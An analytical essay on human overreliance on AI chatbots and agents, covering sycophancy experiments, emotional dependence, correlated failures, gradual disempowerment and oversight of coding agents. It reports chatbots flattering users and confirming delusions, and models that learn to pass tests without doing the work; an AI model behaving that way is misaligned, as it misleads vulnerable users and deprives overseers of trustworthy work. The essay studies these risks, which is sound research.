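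OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI says it is looking for patterns such as exclusive attachment at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and that it now tests new models for these patterns before release.

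The estimate could be far from the true number. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of such rare cases. If 0.1% of users showed these signs, and the system found all of them but also flagged 0.05% of everyone else, it would report 0.15%, and a third of those flagged would be false positives. But a weekly figure also leaves out people who showed signs only in other weeks. It can't be compared with the 1 in 1,200 for severe attachment to Claude, because OpenAI counted people and Sharma and colleagues counted conversations.

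### Experiments with sycophantic answers

Sycophancy could be one cause of emotional reliance, if people come to rely on chatbots that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 models sided with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the community had said yes. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases. Another group of people would presumably also have disagreed with some of the community's verdicts, but probably not with half of them.

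Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. They gave the model hidden instructions to treat some participants' behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and others' as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. After eight rounds of conversation, people with the agreeable model felt more in the right than people with the critical one, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or put things right, by about half a point. A similar experiment, in which 804 people read about an imaginary conflict and an AI's response to it, found larger effects.

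The comparison with a disapproving model may exaggerate the effect of sycophancy. Some of the one-point difference may come from people who felt worse about themselves after a chatbot criticised them, rather than from people who felt better after it flattered them. A third group with a balanced model would have separated these effects. The researchers also could not know who had been in the wrong in the real conflicts, so the disapproving model may have given the worse advice in some cases.

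The word "dependence" in the title is also misleading. In the live conversations, people with the agreeable model trusted it 8% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Wanting to use a model again is very different from being unable to manage without it, and the experiment did not check whether anyone came back. The results help to explain why users approved of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged. Participants were also about equally likely to describe the agreeable and disapproving models as objective, which suggests that many did not realise either was biased.

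The version of the paper published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. It again finds that a single conversation with a sycophantic model makes people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. To show dependence, researchers would have to give some people agreeable chatbots and others balanced ones for months, then compare how many in each group still took their problems to friends.

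### Delusions and suicide

The most serious reports concern people who became delusional or killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Sharma and colleagues found groups of conversations in which Claude told users who believed they were being stalked or persecuted that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED", and others in which it agreed that users were prophets or gods. Some users then appeared to end relationships or confront the supposed conspirators. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems have at times not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and says it is trying to improve safeguards in long conversations.

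Courts are now considering the separate question of whether the chatbots caused the harm. According to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*, a court has combined a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. The claims in those cases remain allegations until a court rules on them.

Individual cases can't show how common such harm is, because they become known through lawsuits and news reports, which favour the most shocking ones. They also seldom show what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Many of them would presumably have been ill anyway, and someone who is becoming delusional may talk to a chatbot about the delusion, just as they might talk to a neighbour.

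But the neighbour would probably express some doubt. A transcript in which a chatbot confirms a delusion for hours is good evidence that the chatbot behaved badly, and it shows a plausible way for an illness to get worse. To estimate how often that happens, researchers would need to compare people at similar risk who did and did not use chatbots.

### Attachment, addiction and benefits

A 2026 review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that the evidence does not establish true attachment or addiction to chatbots. Results from the OpenAI and MIT trial are consistent with that conclusion. After a week of use, participants scored an average of 1.45 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average for problematic use was even closer to the minimum. A few people may have serious problems even when the average is low, but a slightly higher score on such a questionnaire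 is not enough for a diagnosis.

In some conversations, people's use of Claude looks like addiction. In one group that Sharma and colleagues describe, users called Claude their only emotional outlet, and about half of them said this was a problem but carried on. Continuing despite known harm is usually part of the definition of addiction. But a single conversation can't show whether these users had tried to stop, or whether they still felt the same a month later.

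Chatbots may also help people. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even short-term use reduced loneliness, and one suggesting that chatbots may help prevent suicide. But Sharma and colleagues cite two 2025 randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it.

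That does not mean they were worse off. An average effect near zero could also reflect gains for some people and losses for others. Talking to a chatbot may help someone who has nobody to call but harm someone who would otherwise have called a friend. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence on Claude came from people whose human support had collapsed. Most of the others came from people who had some support, but with gaps that Claude seemed to fill.

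## How individual harm differs from large-scale harm, and how one can lead to the other

Individual harm falls on particular people in separate incidents. When a chatbot takes the place of a friend, for example, the harm usually stops with the user and perhaps their family. Large-scale harm affects very many people together, or institutions they depend on. Some researchers expect overreliance to cause large-scale harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites an earlier overview that names overreliance as one of three broad pathways to catastrophe, alongside a single point of failure and misalignment, in which an AI system's goals conflict with people's.

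### What makes a harm large

"Large-scale" mixes together how many people a harm affects, how badly it affects each of them, whether the harms share a cause, whether they are reversible, and whether they damage institutions. A harm can be large-scale in one of these ways but not in the others.

Overreliance on AI systems can harm one person or many. A doctor could accept an AI system's wrong diagnosis, and the patient could die. A million people could take a chatbot's advice on phone contracts and each pay £20 a year more than necessary. A national health service could adopt a system that suggests doses of medicine but gets the dose of one drug wrong for children.

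| | One wrong diagnosis | A million slightly worse contracts | One dosing error across a health service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People harmed** | 1 | 1,000,000 | Perhaps thousands |
| **Harm to each** | Death | £20 a year | Anything from a headache to death |
| **Shared cause** | No | Possibly | Yes |
| **Reversible** | No | Yes, by switching contract | The error is, but some injuries are not |
| **Damage to institutions** | Little | Little | Parents may stop trusting the health service |

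The contracts harm by far the most people, and £20 million a year is a lot of money, but hardly anyone would call it a disaster. The dosing error harms fewer people but is closer to what most people mean by large-scale harm, because a single fault affects all the victims and may discredit an institution they need. The number of victims is therefore not enough to tell whether harm is large-scale. Individual harm can also be as severe as any other for the person affected, as the wrong diagnosis shows.

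Ibrahim and colleagues sort the risks of overreliance differently, by who bears them and when.

| | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| **Health care: individual** | A doctor follows a wrong AI diagnosis | Doctors lose diagnostic skills |
| **Health care: institutional** | Hospitals adopt AI diagnosis without adequate checks | Departments reorganise their work around AI, with less human oversight |
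| **Personal advice: individual** | A user accepts flattering or biased advice | A user's self-worth comes to depend on a chatbot's approval |
| **Personal advice: societal** | Communities follow similar AI advice and make more similar decisions | People come to expect an algorithm's approval for personal choices |

Some of the entries above the individual level are not yet harms. A hospital that doesn't adequately check its AI's output hurts nobody until the AI makes a mistake, and then it hurts one patient at a time. Decisions becoming more similar is a problem only if the decisions get worse or people lose something that variety gave them. If a chatbot persuaded everyone to wear a seat belt, the uniformity would do no harm. Linking individual harm to large-scale harm requires an explanation of how separate mistakes become something larger. They could add up, they could all come from the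 same error, or they could change how institutions work.

### Adding up separate harms

Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have roughly 76,000 severe cases a day. That would come to about 28 million a year. Nobody knows how many of these would do serious damage, but if one in a thousand led someone to lose a job or a marriage, that would affect about 28,000 people a year.

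That would be a great deal of suffering, but it is less clear that it would be a catastrophe. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and governments treat them as a grave public health problem rather than a catastrophe, partly because the deaths are spread out. Hospitals can treat the injured, most of the victims' relatives and neighbours are unhurt and can help, and engineers can learn from this year's crashes before next year's. If the same number of people died in one region in one week, much of that help would be gone.

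Whether this difference matters depends on what someone is trying to prevent. Someone who wants to reduce total suffering may reasonably put preventing the certain ruin of 28,000 lives ahead of preventing an unlikely disaster. But if the worry is the survival of civilisation, individual and large-scale harm differ in kind, because a society can survive many separate misfortunes.

The total can also mislead because it leaves out the benefits. If nine million other people saved £20 on their phone contracts by asking the same chatbot, its advice on contracts did far more good than harm. Offsetting gains against losses makes sense for small sums of money, but much less sense for the patient who died, since other patients' correct diagnoses don't help her.

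Some cases also build on each other, which a simple count misses. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated episodes of situational disempowerment compound, because someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion. For example, a man whose chatbot agrees that his friends despise him may stop seeing them, leaving fewer people to contradict the chatbot the next time. Ten such conversations with him could do more damage than one with each of ten people, or less if the later ones only repeat what he already believes. Either way, the harm is limited to him and those close to him, so compounding makes individual harm worse without making it large-scale.

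### One error that reaches many people

Suppose a million people use an AI system, and each has a 0.1% chance of being harmed by relying on it. On average, 1,000 of them will be harmed. This average is the same whether the system fails different users at different times or fails all of them at once, but the actual number harmed can vary much more if it fails all of them at once.

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. With N users and a probability of harm p for each, it is

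if harms are independent: √(N × p × (1 − p)) = √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

if all users fail together: N × √(p × (1 − p)) = 1,000,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 31,600

If the harms are independent, the number of people harmed will almost always be between 900 and 1,100, so a health service could prepare by keeping 1,100 beds free. If everyone fails together, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody is harmed and a 0.1% chance that a million people are. In that case, the 1,100 beds would almost always be empty, but the health service would be almost a million beds short if the failure happened.

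Real systems fall between these extremes, but a slight tendency to fail together is enough to change the picture. If r is the correlation between any two users' harms, the standard deviation becomes

√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × r))

When r is only 0.001, this comes to about 1,000, more than 30 times the figure for independent harms. Such a small correlation has a large effect because each user shares it with 999,999 others. A developer who compared pairs of users would find their mistakes almost unrelated and could easily overlook the risk.

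Overreliance affects how many people act on an error they all receive. If a system gave a million people the same wrong advice and they accepted it as often as participants accepted wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, about 800,000 would act on it. At the rate for participants who got money and feedback, about 580,000 would. More careful use would spare about 220,000 people, but the harm would still be very large.

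Careful users can help more by reporting the error. If many people make the same mistake because they rely on the same system, one report can lead the developer to correct it for everybody, whereas separate mistakes have to be corrected one person at a time. Shared errors are in this respect easier to reverse, provided that somebody checks the answer against a source that does not contain the same error.

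There may be fewer independent sources of advice if everyone uses the same AI. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. If the doctor, the pharmacist and the patient all consult the same model about a dose, their three opinions come from one source, and their agreement will reassure them even when the model is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that organisations in infrastructure, health care and public safety may buy the same AI systems and so share the same vulnerabilities.

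A monoculture can do damage even if the shared system never fails badly. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) uses a mathematical model of employers choosing among job applicants. It shows that employers can make worse hires overall if they all use the same ranking, even when that ranking is more accurate than any employer's own judgement. Employers who share a ranking all overlook the same good applicants, whom some of them might have noticed using their own judgement. This loss can occur without anyone overrelying on the algorithm, because each employer, considered alone, would be right to rely on it.

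The harm from some shared errors also grows as people act on them. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how traders who use language models to interpret the news could cause a flash crash, a sudden and steep fall in prices. If several models misread the same report, their users would all sell at once, and the falling price could prompt others to sell too. By contrast, one patient's wrong diagnosis does not make the next patient's more likely. But the traders in this example are firms with automated systems, so it is more relevant to how institutions rely on AI than to how individuals rely on chatbots.

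Chatbots may be less prone to shared errors than a dosing system is. People word their questions differently, and a model can answer the same question in different ways, so a flaw may reach only some of the people who ask. The effects of sycophancy also vary, because a model that agrees with everyone leaves users with different false beliefs depending on the opinions they started with. But these harms share a cause, so a training change that made a model more flattering could harm many users in the same week, each in a different way.

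There is some evidence that models also make people's ideas more alike. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who wrote with a language model produced less varied ideas and converged on similar phrases, even after the researchers took the model away. This could make shared errors harder to notice, because fewer people would think of the objection that exposes them. However, the experiments tested writing, and they do not show that a society would lose its ability to spot its mistakes.

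### Gradual disempowerment

Large-scale harm could also happen without any striking error. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system seizes power or has goals of its own. As AI systems become better and cheaper than people at more kinds of work, competition pushes firms and governments to use them. Institutions have so far served people partly because they needed people's help. An employer has to listen to workers who can strike, and a government needs its citizens' taxes and cooperation. As this need shrinks, people have less power to correct institutions that stop serving them, and they may eventually be unable to regain it.

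Each step is open to question. Firms may keep people in some jobs because customers prefer them or the law requires them, but this would only delay the process if AI did most other work. The claim that influence depends on usefulness is more doubtful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But their countries still depend on younger workers, and nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when a state needs hardly anyone's work.

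The claim that people could not regain their influence is the hardest to assess. A slow process gives governments time to tax or nationalize AI companies, but it also gives the companies time to grow powerful enough to resist. And if the companies' owners stay in charge of the AI systems, a few people would hold power over the rest, which is bad but different from humanity as a whole losing power.

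Even if every step in the argument for gradual disempowerment is right, overreliance need not be the cause. A firm that replaces an accountant with a more accurate AI system is not relying on it beyond its abilities. If millions of firms did the same, people would lose their influence even if every firm relied on AI appropriately. Teaching users to spot wrong answers would not prevent this.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual overreliance could still contribute to large-scale harm. Before people have to compete with AI systems that work on their own, they will probably compete with people working with AI assistants. These pairs may be faster or better than people working alone, so they could outcompete them even if the people in the pairs are situationally disempowered and the work departs systematically from what people would have produced by themselves. More and more of the work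 that shapes the economy and culture would then drift away from human values, even though people still held the jobs.

Sharma and colleagues note that some members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. If a pensioner lets a chatbot write a letter that misstates his views, few people are affected, but the same mistake in a member's speech on pensions may influence the law. A few hundred people in such positions could therefore do large-scale harm by relying on a chatbot in ways that would hardly matter for anyone else.

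The evidence supports one part of this link, since people with an AI did better on average than people alone in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. It is much less clear that using AI at work disempowers people. In Claude conversations, the potential for disempowerment was concentrated in personal topics and rare in software development, so the conversations that most often distort people's judgement are mostly not the ones that help firms beat their competitors.

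The distortions would also have to point in roughly the same direction. If a model merely agreed with its users, some speeches would become more generous to pensioners and others less so, and parliament as a whole might not change much. A shared bias, such as a steady preference for cautious compromise, would add up. Customers and voters may also correct the drift by rejecting work they dislike, but only if they notice it. Sharma and colleagues argue for the link but did not test it. The argument also doesn't come from a separate group of researchers, because Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both papers.

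The two kinds of disempowerment also differ in how easily people can recover. Someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote can apologise and write the next one herself. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive, because people shut out of the economy and government have fewer ways to express their values.

### Accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a very capable AI system, with accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until an event it would once have survived causes it to collapse. Kasirzadeh is concerned with institutions that become too fragile to work, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence over institutions that may still work very well.

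Deskilling shows how overreliance might contribute to large-scale harm. Suppose emergency doctors have worked with AI for ten years and have become worse at diagnosing patients without it. If the system fails in one hospital, patients can go to another. But if a cyberattack disables it in every hospital during an epidemic, patients will have to rely on doctors with weakened skills wherever they go. Neither the deskilling nor the attack would have been as dangerous alone. A similar attack on AI used for colonoscopies would do much less harm, because most patients could wait until the system was working again.

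This is plausible for one health service, but much more would have to go wrong for a society to collapse. The harms would have to build up faster than people repair them, and institutions often learn from trouble. After a bad failure, for example, hospitals could make doctors practise without AI. The view is also difficult to test, because a society close to collapse may look just like one coping with ordinary problems. Overreliance would also be only one contributor among many. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, and reducing overreliance would leave most of those in place.

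### How experts rate the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts can revise their answers over several rounds after seeing each other's anonymous ratings and reasons. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 8th when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by severity.

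The two rankings come from different groups. Everyone could name overreliance as a concern, but only experts who said they knew about a risk rated its severity, and 111 said they knew about overreliance. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or may care about things that the severity scale does not capture. The experts may also have treated concern and severity as different questions, since a risk that is almost certain to hurt many people moderately can be a pressing concern without being among the most severe. That would fit the view that overreliance mainly harms individuals.

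Experts rated severity by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparably serious damage to things such as democracy or privacy, for example "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". On average, experts gave each of the 24 risks, including overreliance, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

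Without new precautions, the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. You can't tell from the severity ranking whether overreliance was one of the 18, because the ranking averages over all five severity levels. For example, competitive dynamics (the race between AI developers) and dangerous capabilities had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but their chances of catastrophe were 16.6% and 21.5%.

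A 5% chance of catastrophe from overreliance seems less high if small individual losses can be added together. If each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users lost slightly more than $125 over five years by following bad advice, the total would pass the catastrophic threshold of $100 billion. Some experts did add up losses in this way. One wrote that scams using AI had already passed $20 billion a year, which is the same threshold spread over five years. But the full scale describes financial losses of that size as "economic collapse", which does not fit 800 million people who are each $125 poorer. An expert who gave catastrophe a 5% chance may have meant a large total of individual harms or large-scale harm, and the answers do not show which.

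The method may also have raised the estimates. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, an online display of the results, experts were to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several types of harm. People who have to divide points among five boxes may put a few in each. One expert on overreliance wondered how much cognitive bias influenced round-number adjustments of 5 to 10 points.

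Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts were not trained forecasters and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. They cite forecasting tournaments that estimated probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much worse events, such as the deaths of 800 million people.

Other features of the study could have lowered overreliance's ranking. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may find it easier to picture a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic result of gradual social change. One expert worried about overreliance because it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". The list of risks also had separate entries for the loss of human agency, which covered people handing key decisions to AI, and for the concentration of power. An expert who feared gradual disempowerment would probably have recorded that fear under one of those entries,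 if they expected it by 2030 at all.

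## Arguments for treating individual overreliance as AI safety

People who doubt that individual overreliance will lead to large-scale harm may still have reason to treat it as AI safety. Three arguments for this concern the harm that overreliance itself causes, the people who check AI systems' work, and how developers train the systems.

### The argument from harm

1. Research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.
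2. Overreliance is one way in which people come to harm from AI systems.
3. So research that aims to prevent or reduce overreliance belongs to AI safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the first premise at length. They mention overreliance only briefly, in a list of harms that other researchers have identified, so the argument as a whole is a reconstruction.

They ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, and do not claim that researchers already use the term in this broad sense. They judge each candidate by whether it explains what the field's central research projects have in common and whether it helps to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

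On the first purpose, they point out that the field already contains very different kinds of work. A philosopher who asks whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power has little in common with an engineer who writes software to flag unusual inputs, except that both want to prevent harm from AI. A definition limited to catastrophic harm from future systems would also separate problems that have the same source. For example, language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because they learned from text containing both.

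On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three ways of organising the field. In the Safe Scenario, researchers prioritise the projects they expect to prevent the most harm, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing it. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harm from future systems counts. In the Engineering Scenario, any harm counts, but researchers must use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the Safe Scenario to prevent the most harm, because the other two rule out useful projects in advance. Both would rule out a psychologist's study of why patients believe chatbots, even if it might prevent many injuries.

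This comparison supports the broad definition less than it seems to. Researchers in the Safe Scenario are defined as choosing the most useful projects, so they are bound to do at least as well as researchers who face an extra restriction. Real researchers who adopted the broad definition might still choose projects because they were fashionable or easy to fund. Psychologists and doctors can also study overreliance without calling it AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that the boundaries of a field affect who works together, who gets funding and whom governments listen to. That is plausible, but they do not estimate how much harm changing the boundaries would prevent.

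Another objection is that the broad definition includes too much. For example, it would count a study of neck pain among heavy chatbot users as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that the definition still excludes much work, such as research on who may legitimately hold power, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on how AI could help people flourish. Their reply shows that the definition has limits, but not that those limits are in the right place.

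A better reply is that a topic can belong to a field without being important in it. Medicine covers both colds and cancer, but doctors don't have to give them equal attention. The broad definition also fits how people use the word "safety" elsewhere. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University defined safety as freedom from risk, with society agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. Her definition does not require a large number of victims.

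### Whether the user causes the harm

One objection to the second premise is that overreliance is something a person does. On this view, the chatbot only displayed text about blood-pressure tablets, and the man chose to take them.

Ibrahim and colleagues divide the causes of overreliance into features of the model, the product built around it, and the user. A model may imitate an expert by citing sources in a confident tone. The product may not show how likely an answer is to be wrong. The user may be short of time or know little about the subject. A developer can't give the user more time, but it can change the model and the product, and the experiments on sources and hedged answers suggest that such changes affect how often people accept errors.

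*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes an American regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs a driver to supervise it. The regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers played an apparent role. It also found that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla then recalled two million cars to add alerts and checks through a software update. The drivers had made mistakes, but Tesla could have predicted them and designed the car to account for them.

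Overreliance may also harm people other than the user. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, which trusted a faulty accounting system and wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches. The system did not use AI, but an employer could just as easily make the same mistake with an AI system. Blaming the user would not be an adequate response to the accused staff, who had not relied on the system themselves.

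The objection holds in some cases. If the chatbot had told the man it was unsure, linked to the leaflet and advised him to ring a pharmacist, and he had taken the tablets anyway, the developer would have little left to fix. But in most of the experiments described earlier, the wrong answers came with far less warning.

### The argument from oversight

1. Many measures for keeping AI systems safe work only if people notice when a system is wrong.
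2. People who overrely on AI often fail to notice.
3. Whatever seriously weakens safety measures is a concern for AI safety.
4. So overreliance by the people who check AI systems is a concern for AI safety.

Several researchers hold a version of this argument, though the numbered steps are a reconstruction. Hunter and colleagues recommend reliance drills to keep people properly involved in overseeing decisions made with AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a Google DeepMind paper on very capable future systems. It warns that raters who judge a model's outputs might always defer to an AI assistant that gives them the answer and a persuasive explanation, in which case having a person involved would achieve nothing.

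Safety measures might not need people, since AI systems can check each other. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, had online workers and an AI with a search engine judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI was correct on 87.7% of the sentences, and the average worker on 75.1%.

People were nevertheless more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, getting 71.3% right compared with the AI's 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI had found. These gains of about two to four percentage points over the AI alone may shrink as AI checkers improve. But someone would still have to find out whether the AI checkers were trustworthy, and Jain and colleagues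 argue that only people can confirm what people value.

The third premise would make research on how well overseers sleep part of AI safety, much as aviation safety includes research on tired pilots because a well-designed cockpit is little use if the pilot is asleep. Given that precedent, the premise is less overbroad than it may seem.

### Evidence on people who oversee AI

It is less certain that overreliance affects overseers, the people who matter for this argument. Most participants in the experiments on wrong answers were students or members of the public, whereas overseers may have training, experience and a duty to look for errors. The trial with doctors in Pakistan suggests that training is not enough to prevent overreliance.

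Jain and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared raters with and without an AI assistant on the same difficult sentences. When the assistant's verdict was correct, unaided raters got 71% right, while raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict got about 85% right. But when the assistant was wrong, raters who saw all three did significantly worse than unaided raters, even though the researchers had warned them that it could mislead them. Raters who saw only search results and quotations from sources did better than unaided raters when the assistant was right and no worse when it was wrong.

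The problem remained after raters had practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. But on the difficult sentences, raters who saw the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and level of confidence now did worse overall than those without help. Like the motivated people in Shaw and Nave's experiment, better raters would have got more answers right on their own, so wrong advice could mislead them more often. The raters were online workers rather than specialists, so the result may not hold for professional fact-checkers.

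Programmers also offer useful evidence, because many now supervise coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little help. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants fixed the error in only 28 of 71 cases, even though the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

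Overreliance is a reasonable explanation for 29 of the 43 failures. In those, participants ran only the supplied tests or did something equally general, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In the other 14, participants tested for a problem specific to the task, but chose the wrong problem, misread the result, or found the error and could not fix it. These participants did not accept the code blindly. They may have lacked the skill to check it, and telling them to rely less on the agent would not have helped.

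Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only seven participants were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. The tasks were short and nothing depended on them, so professionals might be more careful with code their customers will use.

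A survey of developers who use coding agents suggests that those who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how they check an agent's code and how they respond when it asks permission to act, for example to run a command or read a file. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This matters because an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

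The 61% includes anyone who often approved even one type of action without close review, and some types may be harmless, so it is not a rate of overreliance. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than others. This may mean that knowing the risks does little to make people careful, or that heavy users of agents both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The developers were also volunteers describing their own habits.

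Having AI help with the checking is not a simple solution either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers read reviews written by a language model. The reviews helped them find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time.

The most serious failures on record come from the military. Kahn and colleagues describe how Patriot, an American missile-defence system, misidentified two friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war, leading to three deaths. In some of that year's Patriot accidents, a trained operator had confirmed the target. Kahn and colleagues blame automation bias, which they trace partly to army guidance that favoured the automatic mode and to training by rote. An official review also found fault with the system's displays and software.

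The US Navy trained crews of its similar Aegis system to put human judgement first. In 1988, an Aegis crew on the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military one descending. The crew relied on the system too little, which shows that overseers can fail through underreliance as well as overreliance.

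These are individual disasters with older technology, and they cannot show how often overseers fail. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that formal research on how developers supervise agents is still lacking. Still, the evidence is good enough to reject the idea that working as an overseer protects people from overreliance. It does not show that overreliance is the main reason oversight fails, since lack of skill, bad displays and stress also contribute.

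### The argument from common cause

1. Training AI systems to win people's short-term approval can make them flatter users, which encourages overreliance.
2. The same training can produce other behaviour that AI safety researchers want to prevent.
3. Research on a shared cause helps with all of its effects.
4. So research on this cause of overreliance belongs to AI safety.

This argument is also a reconstruction. Jain and colleagues come close to its first two premises when they write that unreliable human feedback may reward answers that only look good, including misleading and sycophantic ones, but they take this from earlier research and do not test it. The preference-model test described earlier does not refute the first premise, because Anthropic had not trained that model on approval alone. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example of hate speech and bomb-making has the same structure, with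 training data as the shared cause.

Raters' overreliance may strengthen the link between flattery and other faults. Suppose a rater compares two answers about cold remedies and prefers the wrong one because it is fluent and confident. If enough raters do the same, the next model learns to write more answers like it. Overreliance would then be both a cause and a result of bad training. Developers can limit this by giving raters better evidence or hiring experts.

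A critic of the second premise could answer that many faults have nothing to do with approval. Developers also train models on tasks that software can mark, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. A model may learn to pass the tests without doing the job properly, even though no person approved of its work. This fault and flattery share a deeper cause, which is that the developer rewards something easier to measure than what it really wants. But a cause this general is less useful to researchers, because better raters would reduce flattery without improving the tests.

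Even if the problems have the same cause, they need not belong to one field. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, but cancer and heart specialists train separately and treat different patients. Both want people to stop smoking. Similarly, research on how to train models without rewarding flattery could help both people worried about lonely users and people worried about deceptive future systems. A study of how to help someone rebuild friendships after a year with a companion chatbot would help only the first group.

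### What each argument would establish

The three arguments cover different cases. The table assumes that each of them is sound.

| Case | Harm | Oversight | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man takes the wrong tablets on a chatbot's advice | Yes | No | Only if training on approval shaped the answer |
| A user gives up friends for a chatbot that flatters them | Yes | No | Yes, as far as training caused the flattery |
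| A student learns less because a chatbot does her homework | Yes | Only if she will later need the skill to check AI | No |
| A programmer approves an agent's faulty code | Yes, if it could hurt someone | Yes, if her check is a safety measure | Only if training on approval made the fault harder to see |
| A rater marks a false answer as accurate | Yes, if users later act on answers like it | Yes | Yes, if developers train on the rating |

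If the argument from harm is right, every harmful kind of overreliance is an AI safety concern, but it doesn't follow that any of them deserves much of the field's time or money. The argument also won't persuade people who hold the catastrophic conception, because they reject its first premise.

They should accept the argument from oversight, since people also have to check the systems that could do catastrophic harm. But it applies only where a person's checks protect against a dangerous fault. It doesn't cover the man with the tablets, who was not overseeing the chatbot for anyone else, or most emotional reliance. It partly covers loss of skill. If programmers who learn with AI become worse at finding faults, as Shen and Tamkin's quiz suggests they might, fewer people will be able to supervise coding agents later.

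The argument from common cause would establish the least about overreliance as a whole. It would give AI safety researchers a reason to study how training produces flattery and to share their results with people who study how flattery affects users. Overreliance caused by haste, a badly designed screen or an employer's deadline would need a different argument.

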